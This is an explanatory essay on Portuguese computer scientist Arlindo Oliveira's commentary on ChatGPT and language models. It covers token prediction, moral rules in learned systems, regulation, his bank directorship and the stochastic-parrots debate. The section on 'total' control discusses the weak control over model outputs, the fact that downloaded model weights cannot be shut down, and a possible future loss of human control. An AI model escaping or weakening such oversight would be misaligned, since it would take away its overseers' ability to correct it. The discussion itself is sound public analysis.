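# Arlindo Oliveira's public commentary on ChatGPT and large language models in Portugal

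## Who Arlindo Oliveira is and what he thought about AI before ChatGPT

Arlindo Oliveira (born 1963) is a Portuguese computer scientist. He is a professor at Instituto Superior Técnico, the engineering school of the University of Lisbon, and president of INESC, a research institute in systems and computer engineering. He also explains artificial intelligence to the Portuguese public in newspaper columns, interviews, podcasts, talks and popular books, and had done so for more than five years when the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. ChatGPT is a chatbot that writes replies to typed questions and requests. It runs on a large language model (LLM), a neural network that engineers train on a very large body of text to predict what comes next, and then tune to answer requests. Since ChatGPT's release, Oliveira has spoken to Portuguese audiences about whether such models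 understand what they write and how he expects them to affect work, universities and public debate.

Oliveira arrived at Técnico as a student with a ZX Spectrum, a small home computer, and was sending emails in 1984, according to *Arlindo Oliveira on Atlantic Talks*, a summary of a 2020 podcast by the Luso-American Development Foundation (FLAD). He took his first degree at Técnico in 1986 and a master's in 1989, then went to the University of California, Berkeley, on a Fulbright fellowship and finished his doctorate in 1994. His thesis, "Inductive Learning by Selection of Minimal Complexity Representations", is in machine learning, the branch of AI in which a program draws a general rule from examples.

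Oliveira later took on administrative roles. He chaired the Portuguese Association for Artificial Intelligence in 2004 and 2005 and ran Técnico from 2012 to 2019, according to the *Curriculum Vitae* from Caixa Geral de Depósitos, a bank on whose board he sits. He advises a large law firm and the Portuguese business confederation, and he coordinated the national strategy for AI from July to December 2023. He therefore comments on how companies and the state should adopt AI as someone who has worked with both.

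Oliveira appeared often in the media before ChatGPT. Instituto Superior Técnico's *In the Media*, the list he keeps of his appearances, has close to eighty entries between July 2017 and November 2022. They range from prime-time television debates to a radio programme whose host wondered whether robots would one day miss people.

### How a language model works

In *Inteligência Artificial*, a talk to an audience he took to be mostly lawyers, Oliveira (2018) explained machine learning using the example of driving a car. A driving program has to turn a picture of the road into two numbers, the angle of the steering wheel and the pressure on the pedals, and nobody has managed to write one by hand. Instead, engineers record what the camera sees and what a human driver does, then have the computer work out a program that gets from one to the other. In a neural network, that program takes the form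 of a set of weights, numbers that determine how strongly each artificial neuron acts on the next.

A language model comes from the same reversal. The input is a stretch of text and the output is the next piece of it. Nobody has to supply the right answers, because the text already contains them. During training, the model predicts a hidden next word, and the prediction is compared with the actual word.

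The pieces are tokens, which are words or parts of words. A tokeniser, the program that cuts up the text, might split the first five words of the Portuguese sentence *A capital da Austrália é Camberra* ("The capital of Australia is Canberra") into six tokens: "A", "capital", "da", "Austr", "ália", "é". Each token has a number in a fixed vocabulary, and the network works on these numbers. It combines information from all the tokens so far, layer by layer, and then gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The figures below are invented.

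| Next token after "A capital da Austrália é" | Probability (invented) |
|---|---|
| Cam | 0.70 |
| Sydney | 0.20 |
| uma ("a") | 0.03 |
| all other tokens together | 0.07 |

The program then picks either the most likely token or one drawn at random according to the probabilities. If it picks "Cam", it adds that to the text and runs the whole computation again, and now "berra" might get 0.98. The probability of the full name is 0.70 × 0.98, or about 0.69. The program produces a long reply by repeating this step hundreds of times.

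Training sets the network's weights, which start out random, so its first predictions are random too. For each position in the training text, engineers measure the error as the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that came next. If the next token is "Cam" and the network gave it a probability of 0.70, the error is about 0.36. If the probability was only 0.20, the error is 1.61. An algorithm then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Large models repeat this for trillions of tokens, and their weights come to encode a great deal of grammar and geography, since both help with prediction.

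At this stage the model continues text rather than answering questions. Given a question, it may well produce three more, as if continuing an exam paper. Engineers then tune it to answer by training it further on sample requests with good replies. People also compare alternative replies, and training adjusts the weights to favour the kind they prefer. The tuned model still generates text one token at a time.

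"Sydney" has a probability of 0.20 because the name often appears near "Australia" in ordinary writing. A model that sampled its tokens at random from these probabilities would name the wrong city about one time in five, in a fluent sentence. The procedure doesn't check facts. Training rewards likely text, which is often but not always true.

### Minds without brains

MIT Press published Oliveira's *The Digital Mind* in 2017, before chatbots like ChatGPT existed. *The Digital Mind* claims that advances in computing may produce digital minds, by which Oliveira means minds that run on a computer, whether engineers design them or copy them from a brain. The abstract of his April 2017 talk, *Digital Minds*, refers to both kinds with the phrase "either artificial or natural".

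Oliveira went through his reasoning again for the lawyers in 2018. Alan Turing showed that whatever one computer can compute, another can too, given enough memory and time. Oliveira holds that the brain is itself a computer, so a machine could carry out its computation. Turing's result is mathematical, but the argument depends mainly on the claim about the brain. Oliveira mostly asserted that claim on this occasion, telling his listeners that they could look up the mathematical questions elsewhere.

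Even someone who accepts it can object that a computation matching the brain's need not produce any experience, just as a simulated storm doesn't get anyone wet. This objection applies to "understanding" only in the sense of consciously experiencing meaning. Oliveira's argument is much stronger for understanding in the sense of handling meaning well enough to solve new problems.

In *The Digital Mind*, her 2017 review of the book, Lisa Bellantoni names computing power, energy and researchers' limited knowledge of the brain as the obstacles, and considers the last the hardest. Oliveira made a similar point in the 2018 talk. He estimated that the brain has roughly a million times more synapses than a processor has transistors, but that the transistors are about a million times faster, so raw capacity is about equal. He added that this doesn't help because nobody knows what processing to run.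 Researchers were still far from fully mapping and simulating even the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons.

Oliveira sounded more certain about AI's future in some sources than in others. MIT Press' *The Digital Mind*, the page for a July 2017 podcast interview, says he finds it "difficult to argue" that digital minds will not come into existence. Instituto Superior Técnico's *Professor Arlindo Oliveira launches a book on digital minds* reports without qualification that they will, though he did not know whether as rivals or partners. Two years after the interview, he wrote that general AI, meaning AI as flexible and capable as a person, might perfectly well never exist. He wrote this in an essay in Russell, Domingos and colleagues' *Inteligência Artificial*, a booklet for a June 2019 event at the Lisbon arts centre Culturgest. He may have grown more careful, or a publisher's page and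 a book launch may just leave less room for doubt than an essay does.

The essay is the best statement of his views on AI before language models came to dominate the subject. He wrote that no existing system was truly intelligent in the normal sense of the word. He called these systems "idiots savants", excellent at one task and unable to do anything else. He argued that a program that finds cancer in a scan does not understand what the diagnosis means, does not mind being switched off, and does not feel, think or reason. He also reported, without adopting it, the view of many scientists that intelligence like ours needs a body that acts in the world.

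But he also argued that not knowing how to build such a system does not prove that nobody ever will. A hundred years earlier, people lacked even the concepts for discussing transistors or the internet. Engineers might not need to understand the brain, since a different method could reach the same results. The brain "may not be the only possible support" for an advanced intelligence. It was unthinkable in 2019 that a machine would rediscover relativity or write *Os Lusíadas*, Portugal's national epic, but he would not promise that it would stay unthinkable.

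Oliveira's view was more open than those of some other contributors to the booklet. The British computer scientist Stuart Russell told his interviewer that deep learning models, the many-layered neural networks then in fashion, in a very real sense know nothing, and that the field needed some formal language of logic to go with them. Russell was closer to Oliveira, who had left the question open, on whether AI needs a body, noting that most progress in perception and speech had come without one. In the chapter on language, published three and a half years before ChatGPT's release, André Martins did not expect a machine to converse as fluently as HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, any time soon.

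Oliveira himself was no better at predicting the timing. In the 2018 talk he cited Amara's law, the rule of thumb that people overestimate what a technology will do in the short run and underestimate it in the long run, and said that in five years AI would probably have done less than people expected. By June 2023, five years after the talk, his prediction had more or less held for self-driving cars but not for language.

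### Rules, data and the 2019 interview

His second book on AI, *Inteligência Artificial*, is a short essay for general readers, published in January 2019 by the Francisco Manuel dos Santos Foundation, which had invited him to write it. Instituto Superior Técnico described it in a 2020 brochure as more or less a condensed version of the 2017 book. More than 200 people came to the launch at Técnico. That week the journalist Virgílio Azevedo interviewed him for the newspaper *Expresso*, which published the interview on 2 February as *É muito difícil introduzir regras morais na inteligência artificial* ("It is very difficult to introduce moral rules into artificial intelligence"). A successor to the book, on generative AI (the kind that produces text or images), followed in 2025.

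Asked whether he was an optimist about technology, Oliveira said he was a realist. He thought the realistic view was optimistic, because science and technology had greatly improved people's lives and would continue to do so "if all goes well".

Oliveira expected privacy to become scarcer. He said people did not seem to value it very much, since they post on Facebook and type their searches into Google. He argued that if things were as dark as the historian Yuval Harari describes, with people reduced to a source of data, many more would be running away. He thought the law would probably have to keep the loss of privacy from becoming dangerous. On the whole, he considered a more transparent society a good thing, but he accepted that others would disagree.

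But if people can't use technology without giving their data to the big companies, their continued use of it is weak evidence that they don't mind. Oliveira himself told the lawyers in 2018 that avoiding this was a mirage, and FLAD reports him using the same word in 2020.

The argument behind the interview's headline has held up better. Oliveira explained that for decades researchers built AI from symbols and explicit rules, and they could add a moral rule to such a system like any other. Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics have that form. But rule-based systems coped badly with the uncertainty of the real world, even in tasks such as driving a car. The statistical systems that replaced them learn from data, and they have no place where anyone could write and impose a rule.

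He gave hiring as an example. A company gives the system a long history of past candidates, with their CVs and records of who was promoted and who lost their job, and the system learns from it how to select. There is nowhere to put a rule against selecting by race, and if the history shows that people were chosen by race, the system learns to do the same. He said a company might find that its system never picks candidates with blue eyes and black hair, though nobody intended it. For this reason, there is a growing effort to make systems explainable, so that people can check the criteria as well as the results. He said that combining high-level rules with statistical systems was something "we don't know how to do" yet.

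He thought Parliament could forbid any system to discriminate, but that checking compliance would be harder. Portugal already forbade employers to discriminate by race, and nobody knew whether they obeyed, because companies are opaque about how they hire.

"No place" is a little too strong. Engineers can filter what goes into a system, block some of what comes out, and add a penalty for unequal treatment to the error that training reduces. These measures are imperfect, since a name or a postcode may still reveal race after it has been deleted from the CVs. Developers can also tune a language model to follow principles of conduct, but tuning is more training, so it makes a forbidden reply unlikely, perhaps very unlikely, rather than impossible. Oliveira described a similar difficulty in 2019, before most of his readers had heard of language models.

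ChatGPT was the first system that let the general public try out his ideas. The same program could draft a contract, explain a poem and write computer code, so it was not an idiot savant in his sense. It also had no body, and its network worked very differently from a brain. This raised the question of whether intelligence needs a biological brain, or whether a very different method had begun to reach the same results. It also raised the question of whether anyone can trust a system that has learned what it does from data, when nobody can write into it the rule that it must tell the truth.

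## Explaining ChatGPT to the public, 2022 to 2024

Oliveira went on Rádio Renascença, a national station, to talk about "the computational nature of ChatGPT and its reach", according to *Arlindo Oliveira featured in radio program on Artificial Intelligence*, a notice from INESC-ID, the Lisbon laboratory where he does his research. The notice is undated, but it describes ChatGPT as one of AI's newest products, so it probably comes from early 2023, soon after ChatGPT's release.

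By the spring of 2023, people were arguing about whether to restrain such systems. In March, thousands of people, including Stuart Russell, signed an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training more powerful models for at least six months. A few weeks later, Oliveira appeared on the television programme *Sociedade Civil*. Instituto Superior Técnico's *Arlindo Oliveira at the "Sociedade Civil" TV program* (2023), a news item of 13 April, lists AI regulation among its tags.

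On 19 April, Técnico's alumni association hosted a discussion between Oliveira, two former students and ChatGPT on whether AI was an evolution or a revolution. Vasco Pedro, who runs the translation company Unbabel, thought ChatGPT was an evolution that seemed like a revolution, perhaps because it follows the context of a conversation so well. Instituto Superior Técnico's *Técnico alumni event focused on the debate of artificial intelligence* reports that Oliveira spoke of an "AI boom". The other guest, Madalena Talone, an executive director of the bank Caixa Geral de Depósitos, said AI could show the bank's staff why it had picked a customer for a product, which would make the product easier to sell.

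Oliveira had told *Expresso* in 2019 that people wanted explainable systems so that they could check the criteria behind a decision. Talone's explanations would instead help to close a sale. Language models also make plausible explanations very easy to produce. If one program selects the customer and another writes the reason, the reason may sound right but have little to do with the selection.

His most systematic account of these years was probably a lecture on language models at the Calouste Gulbenkian Foundation in Lisbon, at a conference called *Inteligência Artificial: Que Humanidade?* ("Artificial Intelligence: What Humanity?"). INESC-ID (2023) announced a two-hour event, broadcast live, for 29 May 2023, and named Isabel Trancoso, who works on spoken language processing, as another speaker. Instituto Superior Técnico's *Professor Arlindo Oliveira participated in the Calouste Gulbenkian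 Foundation conference "Inteligência Artificial* dates the lecture to 30 May. He began with the basic concepts, then discussed current and near-term challenges and speculated about a future he thought more distant.

### Two podcasts and the question of trust

*Expresso* gave Oliveira a larger role in *A Próxima Vaga* ("The Next Wave"), a podcast series on AI moderated by Francisco Pinto Balsemão, the newspaper's founder and a former prime minister. Oliveira was a guest in the first episode, in January 2024, with the former minister Miguel Poiares Maduro. According to INESC-ID, they discussed whether the race for AI would change the world order. Oliveira also advised on the science for all twelve episodes.

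Oliveira returned for the last episode of the podcast "A Próxima Vaga", which started from the question of whether AI is here to stay and whether people can trust it completely, according to Instituto Superior Técnico's *Professor Arlindo Oliveira participated in the last podcast "A Próxima Vaga"*. People can't trust it completely, because a program that chooses likely words will sometimes choose false ones. It is harder to say which tasks people can trust it with, and after what checks. Someone who asks for a draft letter will read it before sending it and catch most mistakes. Someone who asks for legal precedents may not be able to tell a real case from an invented one without looking it up. In June 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a filing that cited court cases ChatGPT had made up.

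In another *Expresso* podcast, *Deixar o Mundo Melhor* ("Leaving the World Better"), Oliveira said that computers had learned a great deal, sometimes "so well that we even think they are really intelligent". He said this before March 2024, when Mais Educativa quoted it in an interview titled *Arlindo Oliveira*. He accepted that the learning was real but suggested that the intelligence was only apparent. But a program that has learned to draft contracts and write working code has learned something that most people would call intelligent in a colleague, so anyone who won't call the program intelligent needs to explain what is missing.

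### Language without motives

In an interview, the magazine *Mais Educativa* asked Oliveira whether replacing exclusively human attributes was one of the great challenges of AI. He answered that the human ability to perceive and produce language is closely tied to plans, goals and motivations. He said that language models completely lack these and have no consciousness, emotions or free will.

A text message asking "Is there any milk?" illustrates what he probably meant. The sender wants milk, or wants to know whether to stop at the shop, and will act differently depending on the reply. A language model can produce the same question, but it won't act on the answer. In Oliveira's account, the person writes the sentence as part of a plan, while the model generates it by calculating which words usually follow which.

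This alone does not show that models fail to understand language. He would also need to show that nobody can understand a sentence without having wants of their own, and he didn't argue for that in the interview. That premise is doubtful if understanding means handling meaning well enough to solve new problems. A translator can translate a contract accurately without caring whether either party gets the money. Translators do have other wants, and perhaps they learned what "money" means partly by wanting some. That is a reason to think people learn meaning through their motives, but it doesn't rule out learning it another way.

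The items on his list also differ in kind. Consciousness and emotions are matters of subjective experience, and no accepted test can detect either in a machine. A model's fluent talk about its feelings proves little, because it learned from text written by people who had feelings. Oliveira's denial in 2024 that these systems have either was reasonable, though he stated it with more certainty than anyone could justify.

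A system can have plans and goals in a thin sense without experiencing anything. A chess program searches for moves that lead to checkmate. It doesn't want to win, but describing it as "trying to trap the queen" helps an opponent predict its next move. Researchers can investigate whether a language model has goals in this thin sense by studying how it works and what it does. When Oliveira says that plans are completely absent, he may mean that models don't care about anything, which is plausible, or that nothing in them works as a plan, which is a much riskier claim. It is unclear from the interview which he means.

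Of the things Oliveira said language models lack, free will is the hardest to reconcile with his wider views. In 2018 he had told an audience of lawyers that the brain is a computer. If he still thought so, he needed to explain to readers how a person's computation can be free when a program's can't. He could say that people act freely when they act on their own plans and motives, which is a respectable position in philosophy. But he had already said that models have no plans or motives, so free will would then add nothing to the list.

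Immediately after listing what the models lack, Oliveira said it seemed good to him for machines to have "sensibilidade e empatia" (sensitivity and empathy), because they would be able to identify our needs. *Mais Educativa* also printed the remark as a pull quote. It appears to contradict his previous sentence, since a machine without emotions can't feel empathy.

Oliveira's reason suggests a way to reconcile the two sentences. People use "empathy" both for feeling with someone and for noticing what they feel and need, and the sentences are consistent if he meant the second. Suppose a customer writes that her father died on Tuesday and asks how to cancel his phone contract. A good reply offers condolences, keeps the instructions short and doesn't try to sell her a new contract. To write it, a program has to work out what she needs from a few words, but it doesn't have to feel grief.

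But Oliveira was still crediting machines, or at least future ones, with considerable competence. Identifying an unstated need requires difficult interpretation, and a system that does it reliably understands language in the problem-solving sense. The best reading of the interview is therefore that he denied machines experience and motives but largely did not dispute their competence. His later writing supports this. In a *Público* column that Instituto Superior Técnico's *AI and future knowledge* summarises, he credited language models with remarkable abilities in complex tasks. He had made much the same distinction in 2019, when he wrote about the program that finds cancer in a scan.

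His list of what was missing also seems to describe the models of the day rather than machines in general. In the same interview, he treated AI as the latest extension of the human mind, after Gutenberg's printing press and the internet, which gives people access to a far larger memory than any individual has. He said the one difference now was the possibility of seeing "agregações, com mente e pensamento", roughly "aggregates with mind and thought". The phrase is obscure, and the magazine may have condensed a longer answer. If he meant that such aggregates might think, he had not given up the idea of *The Digital Mind*.

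### Misinformation, privacy and the law

*Mais Educativa* asked Oliveira whether misinformation and the possibility of confusing reality with lies were confirmed threats. He said that misinformation, privacy violations, and disruption to the economy and employment were inherent and significant risks. Under misinformation, he singled out personalised content and deepfakes, which are fabricated recordings or images of real people.

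A deepfake deceives by giving false evidence that something happened. In January 2024, for example, voters in New Hampshire received phone calls in an imitation of President Biden's voice, urging them not to vote in the state's primary. Personalised content need not contain any fabricated evidence. Instead of writing one leaflet for everybody, a campaign can use a language model to write a separate message for each voter, stressing crime to one and hospital waiting times to another, at almost no cost. The voters can't easily compare what they received, and a journalist who wants to check the campaign's claims has to find thousands of versions.

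Personalisation also requires information about the reader, so it makes the loss of privacy more dangerous. In 2019 Oliveira was fairly relaxed about privacy, though he already expected that the law would have to limit its loss, so his 2024 answer changed his emphasis more than his position.

Oliveira presented empathetic machines' ability to identify people's needs as a benefit and personalised misinformation as a risk, without acknowledging that the same ability can serve both. A program that can tell from someone's messages that they are lonely can suggest that they ring a friend. It can also choose the moment to sell them something, or the story most likely to make them angry. Whether the ability helps or harms depends on who runs the program and for what purpose.

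His list is also mostly about what people do with AI, and it leaves out the false statements a model makes when nobody intends to deceive, such as the invented court cases in New York. These were probably the more common problem for an ordinary ChatGPT user in 2024, and a law against deepfakes would not address them.

On regulation, Oliveira wanted a balance that protects human rights without stopping the technology's development, though he admitted that it would not be particularly easy to find. He said this the same month the European Parliament approved the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. He also had policymaking experience, having coordinated Portugal's national AI strategy until the previous December. From 2021 to 2024 he sat on the advisory board of the European Parliament's panel on science and technology, according to Caixa Geral de Depósitos.

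Almost everyone in the debate could accept a balance of this kind, so the disagreement is about particular uses. In his printed answer, Oliveira lists ranking candidates for jobs or university places, self-driving cars, weapons and marketing as ways the technology could bring advantages. The list is strange because in 2019 he used ranking job candidates as an example of how a system learns racial discrimination from a company's records, and the AI Act classifies recruitment and university admissions as high-risk uses. He may have been naming areas where both the benefits and the dangers are large, and the dangers may have been lost in editing. He doesn't say in the printed answer what a regulator should allow in any of these areas.

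### "Total" control

Oliveira told the magazine that he did not think technology was developing too fast for people to control, though he accepted that opinions differ. He also said the worry that technology might advance faster than philosophical reflection was not new. Asked how much control people have over AI, he answered that "at this moment, control is total". He said it was hard to predict whether people might one day lose that control, but that if they did, legislation would address this with specific rules.

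Control was "total" only in the sense that a chatbot in 2024 did nothing until someone typed, and the company running it could shut it down. Control over what a model wrote was much weaker. OpenAI had strong reasons to stop ChatGPT from inventing court cases but had not managed to. Oliveira had explained why in 2019, when he said that systems that learn from data have no place where anyone can write in a rule. Shutting a model down was not always possible either, because some developers had published their models' weights, and no single company can turn off every copy once thousands of people have downloaded them.

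He gets the order of events wrong when he falls back on legislation. Laws apply to the people and companies that build and run AI systems. They can require tests before release or forbid a use, and this works while those people can still obey. If nobody could stop a system any longer, nobody could carry out a new rule. Legislation can help prevent a loss of control, which is an argument for passing it early.

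In the same interview, he predicted that language models would develop from chatbots into intelligent interfaces connected to companies' internal information systems and able to carry out accounting and economic analyses. This made the question of control more pressing, because a model with that access can do more damage by making a mistake than one that only chats. He returned to the question in 2026, when models were taking actions on their own.

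### The criticism of 2023

In June 2023, *Ensino Magazine*, a Portuguese education magazine, published an interview in which a critic said that Oliveira plays down the harms of AI. The critic also complained that the press does not identify Oliveira as a director of Caixa Geral de Depósitos. Oliveira does not appear to have replied publicly.

He was certainly a director of Caixa Geral de Depósitos at the time. The bank announced his appointment as a non-executive director from 4 August 2020 (Caixa Geral de Depósitos, 2020). Non-executive directors oversee a company's managers but do not run it day to day. The Portuguese state, the bank's sole owner, re-elected him in December 2021 for the 2021 to 2024 term (Caixa Geral de Depósitos, *Eleição do novo Conselho de Administração*, 2021). He had also served on the bank's digital advisory board in 2019 and 2020.

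Técnico's report of the alumni debate in April 2023 gives Talone's position at the bank but introduces Oliveira only as a professor, a researcher and the president of INESC, although both men sat on the bank's board. *Mais Educativa* also left out his post at the bank, nine months after the complaint. The post was public, since the bank had announced it and publishes his CV. Academia da Força Aérea, Portugal's air force academy, includes it in a later speaker biography. But someone who read only the article would not have known about it. Editors usually write these introductions and have little room for someone with as many positions as Oliveira, though he could have asked them to include this one.

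How much his role at the bank matters depends on the topic. The bank has no obvious stake in whether language models are conscious, but it does have one in how strictly the law regulates automated decisions about customers. It could also benefit from the kind of system he described in March 2024, a language model connected to a company's own data. When he argues that regulation should not hold back development, it is relevant that he helps oversee a large company that uses AI.

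The charge that Oliveira plays down harms has some support, though he himself raised racial discrimination in hiring in 2019 and called the risks significant in 2024. He tended to mention harms briefly and then reassure his audience, and in the *Mais Educativa* interview he gave very little argument for that reassurance.

Oliveira's seat on the bank's board doesn't make any of his arguments wrong. Anyone can judge the claim that human language depends on motives without knowing about the bank. But he gave no reasons for the statement that control was total, so readers could only take it on his authority, and they needed to know about that connection to decide whether to trust him.

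## Can language models reason and discover? His case in 2025 and 2026

Oliveira's *A Inteligência Artificial Generativa* ("Generative Artificial Intelligence") came out in early 2025. It explains to general readers how the technology works, its uses and its risks. INESC-ID's article *Arlindo Oliveira and the Future of AI*, published on 29 January 2025, attributes the book to wider public interest in AI. The subject had interested mainly specialists when he wrote his earlier essay, but after ChatGPT everybody was discussing it.

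The quotations in that article come from a chatbot built on the text of the book. The chatbot wrote, "I realized that public perception of the subject had changed radically." The sentence is informative and probably true of Oliveira, but the chatbot did not exist at the time, so it had no memory of realizing this.

The book also places generative AI in a long history. INESC-ID's *Thinking machines are a promise or a threat?* (2025) describes the technology as the product of several decades of research on machine learning, which is accurate. Around 1950, the American mathematician Claude Shannon asked people to guess the next letter of an English text, and in 2003 Yoshua Bengio and colleagues published a neural network that predicted the next word. In 2017, researchers at Google introduced the transformer, the network design behind ChatGPT. André Martins and Oliveira both knew this history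 well in 2019, but neither expected fluent machine conversation soon.

On his web page for the English edition of *Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Oliveira asks whether machines will ever "truly think, reason, or even feel as humans do", and whether they could hold rights and responsibilities like ours. Técnico's computer science department (DEI) adds only that the matter is "worth thinking about" in its notice of the book's release, *Professor Arlindo Oliveira released a book on Artificial Intelligence*.

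Rights mostly protect someone's interests, and a machine that feels nothing has no interest in avoiding pain or staying switched on. Responsibilities, by contrast, require an ability to follow rules and some means of enforcement. Companies feel nothing, yet they already have legal rights and responsibilities, such as owning property and paying fines. A parliament could make an AI system liable for damage in the same way, provided the system held money to pay with. Company law doesn't settle whether deleting the system would wrong it, because that depends on whether the system has experiences.

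Oliveira presented the book at the Lisbon Book Fair on 8 June 2025, with Luísa Coheur of INESC-ID and Mário Figueiredo of the Instituto de Telecomunicações. For an hour they discussed privacy, security, misinformation, and whether AI could have emotions, create, reason or, as INESC-ID put it in English, "develop a conscience". They probably meant consciousness, since the Portuguese word *consciência* means both. Oliveira returned to reasoning and creation in a newspaper column that September.

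### Parrots or scientists?

*Público* published the column on 1 September 2025 under the title "Papagaios estocásticos ou os cientistas do futuro?" ("Stochastic parrots or the scientists of the future?"). "Stochastic" means governed by chance. The linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and colleagues introduced the phrase in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021). The paper is mainly about the drawbacks of ever larger models, such as their energy use and the prejudices in training text that nobody had examined.

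Bender and colleagues' argument about meaning is a small part of the paper. They argue that people use language to communicate, but a language model is trained only on text, so it learns which words go together and not what they are about. They describe such a model as stitching sequences together by probability "without any reference to meaning". When the result seems coherent, it is because readers treat it like other people's words and imagine a speaker who meant something.

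Bender had made the case earlier with Alexander Koller, in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), using a story about an octopus. Two people stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an undersea cable. The octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns and begins replying in place of one of them. Its small talk is convincing. Then the other islander writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks. The octopus has never come across a bear or a stick, so it has nothing useful to send.

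According to INESC-ID, the sceptics in Oliveira's column are experts who firmly believe that models will never go beyond predicting probabilities. Spelled out, their argument against machine discovery runs roughly like this:

1. A language model only predicts the next token, using probabilities learned from existing text.
2. A system that only does this can only recombine what was in the text.
3. New knowledge is more than a recombination of existing text.
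4. So a language model cannot create new knowledge.

The premise that language models work by prediction is true, even of a model that writes a correct proof. INESC-ID reports the opposing view as the belief that the technology will eventually "surpass statistics", which wrongly implies that a model must stop predicting before it can discover something.

The correct continuation of a text that begins "4,729 times 8,316 is" is 39,326,364, a number that may well appear nowhere in the training text. A model can reliably give the right digits a high probability only by doing something equivalent to multiplication. Predicting text well can therefore require working out the answer, though experiments are needed to determine how much of this a particular model does.

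The argument also works only if "recombine" changes meaning partway through. In a loose sense, every new theorem, including those people prove, recombines old symbols and accepted steps, so recombination can produce new knowledge. In a strict sense, recombining means producing near-copies of existing passages, and it is not obvious that a system trained on prediction can do nothing else.

According to Instituto Superior Técnico's summary, Oliveira argued that the models had shown remarkable abilities in complex tasks, that new techniques kept improving them, and that there were already signs of "genuinely new discoveries". The signs of discovery are his strongest evidence. A model might do well at a complex task because it has seen thousands of similar ones, and the improvements could stop.

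The summary gives no examples, but Google DeepMind had supplied one in May 2025. In its AlphaEvolve system, language models propose programs, an automatic test scores them, and the models then vary the best ones. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969 needs. There are far too many possible programs for random guesses to have found this method, so the models must have contributed good ones, even if a sceptic would credit the discovery to the test.

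According to Técnico's summary, AI "may surpass human scientists" at creating knowledge in the near future. In INESC-ID's version, he asks about systems of the "(near or far) future", which is more cautious. Both summaries mention close collaboration between human and digital scientists.

Scientists may struggle to remain useful collaborators if AI surpasses them. In chess, a person working with a program could beat the program alone for some years after programs had overtaken the best players, but later the person added little. Scientists might remain useful for longer because somebody has to decide which questions are worth asking, a task that has no equivalent in chess.

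### "The human brain is also a statistical machine"

Oliveira answered the parrot objection more directly on the Portuguese podcast *Despolariza*, probably in 2026. "The human brain is also a statistical machine," he said, in INESC-ID's translation.

There is good evidence that brains do learn from statistics. In *Statistical Learning by 8-Month-Old Infants* (1996), Jenny Saffran, Richard Aslin and Elissa Newport reported playing eight-month-old babies two minutes of artificial speech, made up of four invented three-syllable words in random order with no pauses between them. Within a word, each syllable always led to the same next one, but any of three syllables could follow the end of a word. Afterwards the babies listened for longer to sequences that broke up the words, which suggests that they had found the boundaries from the probabilities alone.

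If brains are statistical and brains understand, then being statistical can't rule out understanding. This defeats the crudest version of the objection, that language models can't understand because they're "only statistics", but it doesn't show that any language model does understand. A spam filter is also statistical, and it doesn't understand the emails it sorts. The babies learned where the invented words began and ended, but those words had no meaning to learn.

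Besides objecting that models use probability, Bender and colleagues had a more specific complaint about what models learn from. A child hears "milk" while seeing, wanting and drinking milk, but the octopus has only the messages sent through the cable. Oliveira's reply is about the method of learning, so it does not address this difference. He had pointed to a similar difference in 2024, when he told Mais Educativa that models lack the motives behind human language.

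*Emergent World Representations* (2022), by Kenneth Li and colleagues, offers a better reply, based on what happens inside a model. They trained a small language model only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or telling it that there was a board. They could still read the contents of each square from the network's internal activity. When they changed that activity to flip a disc, the model's predictions mostly shifted to moves that were legal on the altered board. The model had built a working representation of the board from text alone.

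The Othello result undermines the claim that a system trained on text can learn only which words go together. It doesn't show that ChatGPT has an adequate picture of milk or bears, because a board with 64 squares is much simpler than the world. Oliveira's sentence allows that such a system could learn more than word patterns, but it takes experiments like this one to show whether it does.

In his 2019 essay for Russell and colleagues' booklet, Oliveira suggested that engineers might reach intelligence by a method quite unlike the brain's, but on the podcast he stressed the similarity between language models and the brain. These positions are compatible, because both could learn from statistics and differ in almost everything else. But a similarity that general doesn't support much.

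### Evidence from mathematics

In July 2025, six weeks before the *Público* column, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that one of its experimental language models had reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils. Each model solved five of the six problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. The problems were new, so the models could not simply repeat answers from their training text.

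Solving such problems takes reasoning but adds nothing to mathematics, because the people who set them already had solutions. AlphaEvolve, however, found a new way to multiply matrices. Nobody had published a method with 48 multiplications, so there was none in the training text to copy. This result is a counterexample to the claim that a language model cannot create new knowledge, at least when the model works with a program that tests its ideas.

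Mathematics is also a difficult case for the idea that readers supply the meaning. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which combines a language model with learning by trial and error, solved three of the 2024 Olympiad's problems by writing proofs for a proof checker. A proof checker such as Lean is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. It doesn't fill in missing meaning as a human reader might, so it would reject a text that merely resembled a proof.

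Someone who shares Bender's view could reply that formal mathematics is the one subject in which manipulating symbols correctly is enough, so success there shows little about whether a model connects the word "bear" with bears. That is a fair point about reference to the physical world, but anyone who makes it gives up the claim that predicting text can't produce reasoning. There is no longer serious doubt that the best models can handle mathematical meaning well enough to solve new problems.

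Lean can check whether a proof is correct, but not whether its author felt anything while finding it. Oliveira's 2024 denial that the models are conscious is therefore as plausible, and as hard to test, as it was before. The Olympiad models also didn't choose their problems out of curiosity, since the contest's organisers set them.

That division of labour, in which people choose the questions, fits his forecast of collaboration. Progress in mathematics can only partly support what he wrote about AI surpassing human scientists, because he was writing about knowledge in general and a proof needs no equipment. A biologist with an excellent hypothesis still has to wait for the cells to grow. Rapid progress on problems whose answers a computer can check is therefore weak evidence about how soon AI will overtake people in a laboratory.

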